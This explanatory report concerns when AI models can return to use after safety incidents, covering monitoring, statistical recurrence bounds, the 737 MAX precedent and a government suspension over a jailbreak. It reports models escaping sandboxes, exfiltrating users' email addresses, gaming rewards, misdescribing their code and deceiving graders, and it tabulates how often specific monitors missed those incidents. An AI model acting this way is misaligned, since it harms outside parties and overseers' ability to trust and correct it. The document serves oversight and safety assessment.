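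Anthropic tries not to train on its models' written reasoning, because it worries that doing so teaches them to hide how they reach their decisions. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that this happened by accident in a fraction of the company's training runs. Anthropic has since added technical protections. A policy against such training is therefore not enough, and a reviewer should ask the developer for evidence that the written reasoning played no part in the reward.

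Tests should also score what the model did, regardless of how it described its actions. Anthropic's 82% figure is based on harmful actions, so a model could not lower it by leaving an admission out of its reasoning. Checking actions takes more work. peralice at first thought an automated grader had wrongly flagged Fable 5.2 for cheating, because the model's description of its solution looked honest. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had described, so the grader was right.

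A developer could also keep one detection method out of the repair. If it trains the model against one monitor, and the model then does well on that monitor but badly on the one held out, the repair has probably hidden some of the problem. If both monitors show a similar fall in the bad behaviour, the developer has better reason to believe that the behaviour itself has changed.

### What to watch after return

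No set of tests includes every situation the model will meet in real use. Anthropic says that before the incidents it had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can reveal mistakes, unapproved strategies and attempts at unauthorised actions, and can then trigger automatic safeguards or a human review.

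Once a model is back in deployment, the developer should also watch for the behaviour that caused the incident and for the milder signs that came before it. Mild signs can be worth acting on. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its rewards, and returned to a version from three days earlier, before the habit appeared.

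Monitors should cover the model's actions and network traffic as well as its written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, so visible reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing.

The coverage of monitoring matters as much as its quality. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It says its earlier security work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Before a model returns, the developer should list every place where it will run, including test environments and partners' systems, and confirm that a monitor covers each one.

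The developer should test the monitor on the original incident, too. Anthropic ran several of its monitors over the records of the three main incidents, with very different results:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time monitor for sandbox escapes | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% | Blocked 7% |
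| Review after the fact | Flagged about 1%, so probably missed | Flagged about 50% of the attack | Caught |

Anthropic built the real-time monitor after the incidents, so its perfect record partly reflects testing on cases Anthropic already knew about. The after-the-fact review did worst on the most serious incident, and an average across the three incidents would have hidden this. Anthropic has since added another monitor aimed at incidents of this kind.

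### How fast someone has to react

In the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 settled on its plan within its first 70 actions and published the package more than 1,300 actions later. The sessions lasted at least ten hours. If the actions were evenly spaced, a person would have had about seven hours to step in.

Opus 4.7 moved much faster. In a session of more than 2,000 actions, it began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions after it found the real company. On the same assumption, that left between 7 and 25 minutes to intervene. Even OpenAI's 30-minute limit for staff to show that a serious alarm is false would have been too long, unless the system had stopped the model first.

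An automatic system therefore has to intervene first. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The Claude Code classifier blocks the action but lets the model continue, and asks the user only after three blocks in a row. In limited reruns, Opus 4.7 usually gave up its attack after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Ending the task is the safer choice for a model that has just returned to deployment.

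A person must still decide whether the work can resume. The monitor on OpenAI's restored long-running model pauses the session and alerts the user, who can continue if the alarm seems false. This is reasonable for minor alarms, since the user knows the task best. But the user also wants the task finished, and may not be able to judge well whether the model is repeating an old fault. Alarms that resemble the original incident should go to someone on call who has no stake in the task and has the authority to stop every copy of the model.

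Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. It is now tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. A developer could require reviewers to give a written reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck a random sample.

### When to withdraw the model again

Before the model returns, the developer should decide what would trigger a second withdrawal, because there will be more pressure to keep the model running once it is back in use. A confirmed repeat of the original behaviour against a real outside system should be enough, even if nobody was hurt. Discovering that a monitor has stopped working should also be enough, because the case for returning the model usually depends on it. For less serious signs, the developer should set a limit on how often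 they can occur, based on the tests and how much risk it has agreed to accept. If the model tried to leave its sandbox in 1 of every 1,000 test sessions but tries in 1 of every 100 sessions after its return, the tests did not represent its real work, and the developer no longer has good evidence that the model is safe.

The withdrawal can be partial, but this is safe only if the developer knows where the fault can appear. Otherwise, the developer should stop the model everywhere and restore uses one at a time. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused security evaluations by outside partners and, briefly, its own. It restarted its own once the new monitoring was in place, and let partners resume under required practices, including checks that each exercise is solvable and its sandbox is sealed. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By the end of August,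 most training had resumed, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review.

### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of computing, so work that costs $10 million in computing would need another $2 million for monitoring. Checking a random tenth of sessions would reduce the monitoring cost to $200,000, but would miss a failure confined to a single session nine times out of ten. A developer with a limited budget would do better to monitor every session in which the model can run code or reach the internet, and to sample the rest.

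False alarms interrupt legitimate work, and the 20% may not account for this. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, largely because the prompts openly described an attack. For the same reason, they would have blocked the exercises even if the models had behaved perfectly, and Anthropic does not use them in security evaluations. Better monitors can reduce these interruptions. According to Pogorelec, the safeguards on Fable 5.2 stopped 55% fewer requests in early testing, and Anthropic maintains that they protect as well as the previous version's. An outside tester should check a claim like that before a developer relies on it, because a monitor that has become less sensitive would also block fewer requests.

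## Estimating the chance of recurrence and setting a threshold

A developer can estimate the chance that a repaired model will repeat its failure, but the estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the tests match real use. Relatively few tests without a failure are enough to rule out frequent failures. Ruling out rare failures takes far more tests, and no realistic number is enough for catastrophic ones. When the harm would be limited, a developer can work out how low the chance has to be, but catastrophic harm requires an absolute limit.

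### What clean replays can rule out

Suppose a repaired model has the same chance, p, of failing in every replay of the incident. If the replays are independent, so that the result of one does not affect the next, the chance of n clean replays in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

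p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than 5% of such test series would have no failures.

After 3,000 clean replays, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. Suppose the model handles 10 million sessions a day and the risky situation arises once in 100,000 sessions. That situation then arises 100 times a day, and a model with a 0.1% failure rate would still fail about once every ten days. The replays cannot rule out failures that frequent, though the true rate may be lower.

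Holding recurrences to one a year takes much more testing. The model meets the risky situation 36,500 times a year, so the bound has to be 1 in 36,500, which requires 3 × 36,500 = 109,500 clean replays. If a replay is one short exchange, a developer can probably run that many. If each replay lasts ten hours, like the sessions in Anthropic's incidents, the tests take 1.1 million hours, or about 46 days with 1,000 copies running at once.

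The 3 in the rule comes from choosing 95% confidence. The developer would need about 168,000 clean replays at 99%, but only about 25,000 at 50%, a level car makers sometimes accept for vehicle components.

One failure raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to 6.3/n. These figures come from the exact method, which *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models. When the tests produce no failures, the method's lower bound is zero, so evaluators cannot tell from clean replays whether a model is fixed or still fails once in a million attempts.

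The forecast also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate per response by the expected number of queries, and does this for three definitions of failure. The narrowest includes only harmful answers, and the broadest adds gibberish and failures to refuse. A developer that chooses its definition after the tests can choose the one that gives the failure rate it wants.

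### Prior belief and dependent tests

The rule of three ignores everything the developer knew before testing. Bayes' rule combines that knowledge with the results. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 30% chance that the repair failed, and that a model with a failed repair would misbehave in 5% of replays. A model with a successful repair never does. After 100 clean replays, the chance that the repair failed is:

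(0.3 × 0.95¹⁰⁰) ÷ (0.3 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ + 0.7) ≈ 0.25%

This is a strong result from only 100 tests, but it assumes that the model behaves in a replay as it would in real use. If the model recognises 80% of replays as tests and behaves well in those, a failed repair shows up in only 1% of replays instead of 5%. The same calculation with 0.99¹⁰⁰ then gives about 14%. The developer would need about 510 clean replays to get back down to 0.25%.

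Both calculations treat the replays as independent. But a model that recognises one replay will probably recognise others built in the same way. In the extreme case, there is an 80% chance that it recognises all 100 and a 20% chance that it recognises none:

| If the repair failed, the model | Chance of 100 clean replays | Chance that the repair failed, after 100 clean replays |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves in 5% of replays | 0.6% | 0.25% |
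| Recognises each replay with 80% probability, independently | 37% | 14% |
| Recognises either all the replays (80% chance) or none | 80% | 26% |

In the last case, the tests have barely changed the developer's starting estimate of 30%. Running a million more would not help, so the developer needs a different kind of test.

Dependence between replays is a problem even if the model never detects that it is being tested. A developer might get 3,000 replays by rerunning 30 recorded sessions 100 times each. If the outcome depends mostly on the session, this is closer to 30 independent tests than to 3,000, and the upper bound is about 10% instead of 0.1%. There is good reason to think the session matters this much, because Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change the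 chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Salako and Zhao (2022) adapt the statistics in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* to software whose chance of failing depends on whether it failed on the previous run.

The starting figures also need justification. The developer can estimate the 5% rate by replaying the incident with the unrepaired model, but a repair that partly worked would leave a lower rate, which is harder to detect. If a failed repair caused misbehaviour in only 0.1% of replays, there would still be a 28% chance that the repair had failed after 100 clean replays.

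The 30% is harder to justify. After n successes in n attempts, one formula for someone with no prior opinion puts the chance that the next attempt will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer whose last four repairs all held should therefore expect about a 17% chance that the next one will fail, assuming the repairs are comparable. At OpenAI in July 2026, the behaviour came back within days of a repair, which is a reason not to start much lower.

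### The limits of testing

That formula appears in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), an influential paper on safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that testing could not come close to showing that software met the strictest safety requirements. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion (10⁹) flying hours.

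If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, and the observer had no prior opinion about its reliability, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000. For a 50% chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch the program run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

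A stronger prior belief in the system's reliability shortens the test needed, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000 hours. The observer essentially has to believe in those even odds before testing begins.

Finding and fixing faults also becomes less productive over time, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In one military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of running.

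Most statistical models assume that fixes are perfect, but as Littlewood and Strigini point out, a bad fix can introduce a new fault of any severity. The only way they saw to become confident in a fix was to run the software for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

Self-driving cars face the same problem. In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND research institute, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles of driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

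Those figures assume a perfect record. If the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

One objection is that engineers know more about a car than its mileage before they put it on the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had revisited the RAND calculation argued that it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. The researcher also defended simple calculations as a way to rule out claims. Their assumptions are usually too generous, so a claim that fails even under them is certainly overoptimistic.

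Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors use prior confidence without overstating it. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could honestly supply. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that the conservative version needs only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then uses the complete set of probabilities that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic answer.

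In the earlier example, the defensible belief might be a 70% chance that the repair worked completely. Suppose the developer wants to know whether the failure rate is below 0.1%. The most pessimistic assumption is that a failed repair leaves a rate just above 0.1%, the hardest unacceptable rate to detect. Under that assumption, 100 clean replays raise the developer's confidence that the rate is acceptable only from 70% to 72%, and 3,000 raise it to 98%. The earlier figure of 0.25% after 100 replays depended almost entirely on assuming that a failed repair would cause failures in 5% of replays.

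Tests from before a change can also provide some evidence. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to a setting with fewer difficult situations. With 200 clean tests in the new setting, confidence in the vehicle was 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean tests from the old setting raised it to only about 89.9%, and further old tests added little. A developer should expect a similar limit on how much confidence a model's record from before its repair can add, and unlike the vehicle's clean tests, that record includes the incident.

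### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A developer who records only whether the model failed each replay loses information, because a model that nearly took the harmful step counts as clean, just like one that came nowhere near it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how likely each query is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it has not done so yet. It does this by sampling many answers to the same query, or by using the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.

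Most of the risk usually comes from a few queries. Jones and colleagues found that the probability of the most dangerous query producing the unwanted behavior grows predictably with the number of queries, so they could extrapolate from a small test to a much larger deployment. They converted each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fitted a straight line through the ten highest scores, plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least that high.

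In practice, each tenfold increase in queries shrinks the size of the exponent in the highest probability of the behaviour by the same proportion. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the most dangerous 1% each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of producing the behaviour, and the most dangerous 0.1% have at least a 10⁻⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries would therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, although the behaviour would almost certainly not have appeared in a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each.

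When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. That is good for a hundredfold extrapolation, but a tenfold error is the difference between one recurrence a year and one every five weeks. In their tests of the most dangerous query, the method also underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It relies on only ten scores and assumes that the test queries resemble real ones.

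Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests and found that making each request only once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was made once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was made 10,000 times.

To avoid so much sampling, Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, then correct for the alteration. Suppose the altered model gives 10 harmful answers in 500 attempts, and the original was 200 times less likely to give each of them. Each then counts as 1/200 of a failure, so the original's estimated failure rate is 10 ÷ 200 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original directly would take about 10,000 attempts to see one failure. They report that the method matched direct sampling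 with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

A developer could try this at the point in a recorded session where the old model took its harmful step. However, the method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack, and the experiments covered single answers instead of sessions with hundreds of actions.

The rates of very rare failures remain hard to measure. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), direct sampling is impractical for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's method of simulating deployment also loses precision as events become rarer. Deliberately searching for the worst failures finds them but does not show how often users would encounter them.

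### Staged return as a statistical test

A staged return, which brings a system back to a few users or tasks first, lets the developer collect evidence from real use while limiting the damage if the repair has failed. Aircraft makers do something similar. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that a new aircraft type may make 1,000 test flights before certification, while the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights in service. The tests cannot support a prediction about the type's whole lifetime, but they may be enough to justify six months of flying by a small fleet. If those months go well, they help to justify the next six with a larger fleet.

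*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version for self-driving cars, called confidence bootstrapping, which uses conservative Bayesian inference to decide how much further driving the evidence supports at each stage. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of how large each step should be. After 1,000 clean encounters with the risky situation, an observer with no prior opinion should give a 91% chance that the next 100 will be clean, but only a 50% chance that the next 1,000 will be.

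The table shows what happens at different levels of use for the repaired model with a 14% chance that its repair failed. In this example, a failed repair would cause a recurrence in 5% of real risky situations, and the developer needs a week to notice a recurrence and withdraw the model again.

| Share of normal use | Risky situations per day | Days to observe 60 | Further recurrences in the week before withdrawal, if the repair failed |
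|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 600 | 0.035 |
| 1% | 1 | 60 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 10 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0.6 | 35 |

If 60 risky situations pass without a recurrence, the chance that the repair failed drops from 14% to about 0.7%. It would take about 300 replays to lower the chance that far, because the model recognises most of them.

A staged return begins with limited use, which reduces the number of recurrences that follow the first before anyone reacts. This helps most when detection is slow. Detection can take a long time, and one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for about seven months. At every stage, however, the developer learns that the repair failed only when the incident recurs, so a staged return is the wrong way to test a repair if even one recurrence would be intolerable.

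A stage can also be too small to show whether the repair worked. At 0.1% of normal use, a quiet month would include about three risky situations, and a model with a failed repair would get through them without a recurrence 86% of the time. Stages, like monitoring periods, should therefore end after a set amount of relevant work rather than a set time. The early users should resemble the later ones. A trial with trusted partners provides little evidence of how the model will respond to attackers, who may not get access until the last stage.

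New results arrive every day during a staged return, and stopping as soon as they look good raises the chance of passing a model that exceeds the failure limit. Suppose the limit is a failure rate of 0.1% and the model's true rate is just above it. The developer could pass the model after about 3,000 trials with no failures or, if there has been a failure, continue and pass it at about 4,740 trials with one failure, 6,300 with two or 7,750 with three. Each rule used alone would wrongly pass the model about 5% of the time. A developer that tries all four in turn will wrongly pass it about 11% of the time, and more checks would raise that figure.

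The simplest solution is to fix the number of trials in advance and decide only after they are complete. Another is to use a bound that remains valid whenever the developer stops, such as the one Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) developed in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. The method is based on a series of bets against the claim that the system is still too risky. If the claim is true, the bets are at best fair to the gambler, who therefore has no more than a 5% chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 20. Reaching that multiple is good evidence against the claim, no matter when it happens.

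Li and colleagues use this idea to estimate the chance that the next session will reveal a type of failure not seen before. This is useful after a repair, because replays of the incident measure only the old failure. The traditional Good-Turing estimate divides the number of failure types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 10,000 sessions produced five such types, the chance that the next session will reveal a new type is about 0.05%.

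Li and colleagues tested their bound on records of real coding sessions and found it tighter than a standard Good-Turing bound, even though the standard bound is valid only if the data are checked only once. The basic method assumes that test tasks come from the same mix as real ones. An extension allows the mixes to differ, but the developer has to know how they differ.

### Where to set the threshold

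None of these methods determines how much risk is acceptable. When the harm is limited, a developer can compare the harm that further testing would probably prevent with the benefit that people would lose in the meantime. Keep testing if:

q × d × N × H > B × t

Here q is the chance that the repair failed, d is the share of failed repairs that the extra testing would catch, N is the number of recurrences before the developer could withdraw the system again, and H is the harm from each one. B is the benefit lost per day and t is the number of days the testing would take. Rearranging gives the highest acceptable chance that the repair failed:

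q = (B × t) ÷ (d × N × H)

Suppose the system is worth $2 million a day to its users, and ten more days of testing would catch 90% of failed repairs. At full use, a failed repair would cause 36 recurrences before withdrawal: the first, then 35 over the following week. If each recurrence does $10 million of harm, the threshold is 20 ÷ (0.9 × 36 × 10), or about 6%. A model with a 14% chance of a failed repair should stay off, and one with a 0.25% chance should return. If the developer could withdraw the model within a day, a failed repair would cause only six recurrences, and the threshold would rise to 37%. Faster detection can therefore justify an earlier return, just as more testing can.

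If each recurrence does only $1 million of harm, the threshold rises to 62%, so a model that will probably fail again can qualify for return. Returning it may be reasonable if the people who benefit also bear the harm and agree to the risk, but it is much harder to defend if the harm falls on outsiders. Under the formula, a dollar gained by a customer offsets a dollar lost by an outsider, so anyone using it should at least count harm to outsiders in full and not count the developer's lost revenue as a benefit to users.

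The comparison becomes unreliable when a recurrence could be catastrophic. If H is very large, the answer depends on whether q is one in a million or one in a billion, and no test can distinguish the two. The developer also cannot correct a mistaken decision to redeploy by withdrawing the system after the first recurrence. These are the main reasons to set an absolute limit on the chance of catastrophe, which no benefit can justify exceeding.

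The aviation requirement, a seemingly extreme failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, is a limit of this kind. Littlewood and Strigini note that it amounts to about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Since each aircraft has many critical systems, they considered the requirement reasonable even though nobody could show that software met it.

An AI developer could likewise start with an acceptable total risk for all copies of a model and work backwards. If the limit were, for example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year, and the copies together faced 36,500 risky situations a year, the model could fail in no more than about 1 in 365 million of them. Showing this by replaying situations would take about 1.1 billion replays without a failure.

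An absolute limit also has drawbacks. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately reliable robot could still be safer than the surgeon it replaces. A strict limit on the robot's failures would then lead to more deaths. And if nobody can show that a system meets the limit, enforcing the limit amounts to banning the system.

A developer can avoid this problem only by relying on something other than the model's good behaviour, such as permanently removing the access it would need to cause the catastrophe. Adding safeguards helps less than it may seem. Two monitors that each miss one harmful action in 1,000 would together miss one in a million only if their mistakes were independent. In the experiments Littlewood and Strigini cite, programs written by separate teams tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

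### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia after a faulty sensor caused the aircraft's MCAS software to push the nose down repeatedly. The following month the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. It then estimated the chance of another crash while Boeing worked on a permanent fix.

The House Transportation Committee's 2020 report on the Boeing 737 MAX describes a risk estimate that the FAA prepared in December 2018, after the Lion Air crash. The FAA predicted that, without a software fix, an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 further fatal crashes over 30 years, killing over 2,900 people. The FAA let the MAX keep flying, and Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months after the Lion Air crash, bringing the fleet to 387. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines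 MAX crashed, killing everyone on board.

The prediction of 15 crashes covered 30 years, but the FAA expected a fix by July 2019, so the case for grounding the aircraft was weaker than the total suggests. Spread evenly over the full fleet and its lifetime, 15 crashes is about one a year for every 10,000 aircraft. With around 350 aircraft flying for seven months, the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about 2%. The FAA's figure of roughly 190 deaths per crash then gives an average of about four deaths. This rough calculation makes the decision easier to understand, though four expected deaths is still a lot to accept for seven months of flying.

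The estimate also assumed that only 1 in 100 pilots would fail to respond correctly if MCAS misfired. The FAA was relying on pilots as its safeguard without good evidence of how often they would fail. One of Boeing's test pilots had responded too slowly in a simulator test and judged that the outcome would have been catastrophic in real flight. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared this result with the FAA. If the true failure rate had been 1 in 10, the chance of a crash before the fix would have been about 19%, and the expected number of deaths would have been about 40.

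Steve Dickson, who became FAA administrator after the crashes, told Congress that no number of accidents was acceptable and that the agency had not known the root cause when it made the estimate. He later wrote that the FAA had known about the faulty sensor and its effect on MCAS. An unclear cause would have been a reason to ground the aircraft anyway, since nobody can be confident in a temporary fix for an unknown fault. "No accident is acceptable" also does not work as a threshold if the agency lets an aircraft fly while predicting more accidents.

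Later reviews criticised both the method and the FAA's use of it. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) advised conservative assumptions where analysts had to rely on judgement instead of data. According to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*, the FAA declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the National Academies' experts. HSToday reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general told the FAA to document how it makes urgent safety decisions, such as whether to ground a fleet.

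The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order 20 months later. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) lists the steps taken in between. Boeing redesigned the software to use two flight control computers at once, and the FAA tested how the new design handled failures. Crews from four airlines took part in pilot workload tests, and the FAA audited the software twice and flew the aircraft for a week of certification tests. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped check the new pilot training. A board of experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed the changes, and the FAA dealt with all the board's recommendations on the aircraft's return before lifting the order.

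The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order* (2020) lifted the grounding but still required airlines to make the corrections to each existing US aircraft before it flew again, and to complete pilot training and maintenance. The FAA also inspected newly built aircraft individually instead of leaving this to Boeing. According to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. ends Boeing 737 MAX flight ban after crash probes* (2020), Boeing planned to monitor every MAX flight around the clock. The wait was expensive, with 391 of the aircraft in storage at airlines and about 450 more built but not delivered, by FlightGlobal's count.

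The conditions in the FAA's timeline did not include a numerical limit on the chance of another crash, and a week of test flights could not have shown that such a limit had been met. The case for return rested mainly on knowing what had gone wrong and changing the design to prevent it from happening again. AI developers can likewise find and fix a cause such as an open internet connection, but they cannot inspect a change to a model's weights the way engineers can inspect a design change. After retraining, they therefore have to rely more on statistical evidence and on limiting what the model can do.

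## Who decides, and what they have required

The FAA had the legal power to ground the 737 MAX until Boeing and the airlines met its conditions. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a comparable procedure for AI models. Developers have usually decided when to bring a model back, and outside evaluators have investigated some incidents but had no say in the return. When the US government forced two models out of use in June 2026, it relied on export controls, which exist mainly to limit foreign access to sensitive technology.

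### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, it received a government order barring all foreign nationals from using them, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

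The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud computing provider, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted.

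Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, sets out the company's objections. The government's letter did not explain the security concern, and officials had given only verbal evidence. The vulnerabilities in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

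Anthropic also argued that probably no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so a rule that any model with one must be recalled would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The objection about process is hard to answer, because a developer cannot fix a fault that nobody has described to it. The objection about severity deserved some caution at first, because it came within hours from the company with the most to lose. Anthropic's later tests supported it. Several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

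Anthropic repaired the safeguards anyway. It worked with the government to train the new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and accepted that the classifier would also block more harmless coding and debugging requests. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, tried the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

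On 26 June the government let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day, 19 days after the order. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, but nobody outside the talks could check whether a model meets that description.

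### Was blocking one technique the right test?

The government had seen a safeguard fail and could not know in the first few days how far the failure extended. Requiring Anthropic to fix that particular failure gave both sides a clear goal they could test quickly, whereas asking whether the model was "safe" would have been vague.

But if weaker models can find the same vulnerabilities, stopping Fable 5 from finding them protects hardly anyone. When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, which is one of those weaker models. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request, the user may get much the same help. The disruption to people with harmless requests was more certain than the benefit.

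CAISI's tests do not explain the decision to restore access either. If the old safeguards were already extraordinarily strong, a good result for the new ones is little evidence that the model went from unacceptable to acceptable. The government may have decided that the original finding was less serious than it had feared, or it may have wanted that specific flaw fixed regardless of the wider test results.

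A 99% block rate can also sound safer than it is. If one attempt in 100 gets through and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic notes that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker needs. A better measure would be how much skill and effort it takes to get something dangerous out of the model.

The government could instead have asked whether skilled testers could, in a fixed amount of time, find any bypass that gave attackers a serious ability they could not get elsewhere. This test would have required searching for new techniques as well as checking the old one. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Fable 5 would probably have passed it even before the repair.

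If that test lets every developer justify a dangerous ability by pointing to a competitor's model, the accepted level of risk will rise with each release. A regulator could prevent this by basing the comparison on the tools available on a particular date, or by ruling out some abilities no matter who else offers them. The regulator should also repeat the comparison independently, because the evidence that other models could do the same came from the company that wanted to redeploy its model.

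Anthropic has since proposed a scale for rating the severity of a jailbreak, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
- Breadth: how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
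- Discoverability: how easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

Amazon's finding would score low on the first two, if Anthropic's account is right. An agreed scale might therefore have shortened or prevented the dispute. But the proposal does not explain how to combine the four scores, and it does not link any score to withdrawing or redeploying a model. Anthropic says only that it would immediately start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks. The scale rates techniques that people use against a model, so it also would not cover a model that causes harm on its own initiative, as Mythos 5 did in the PyPI incident.

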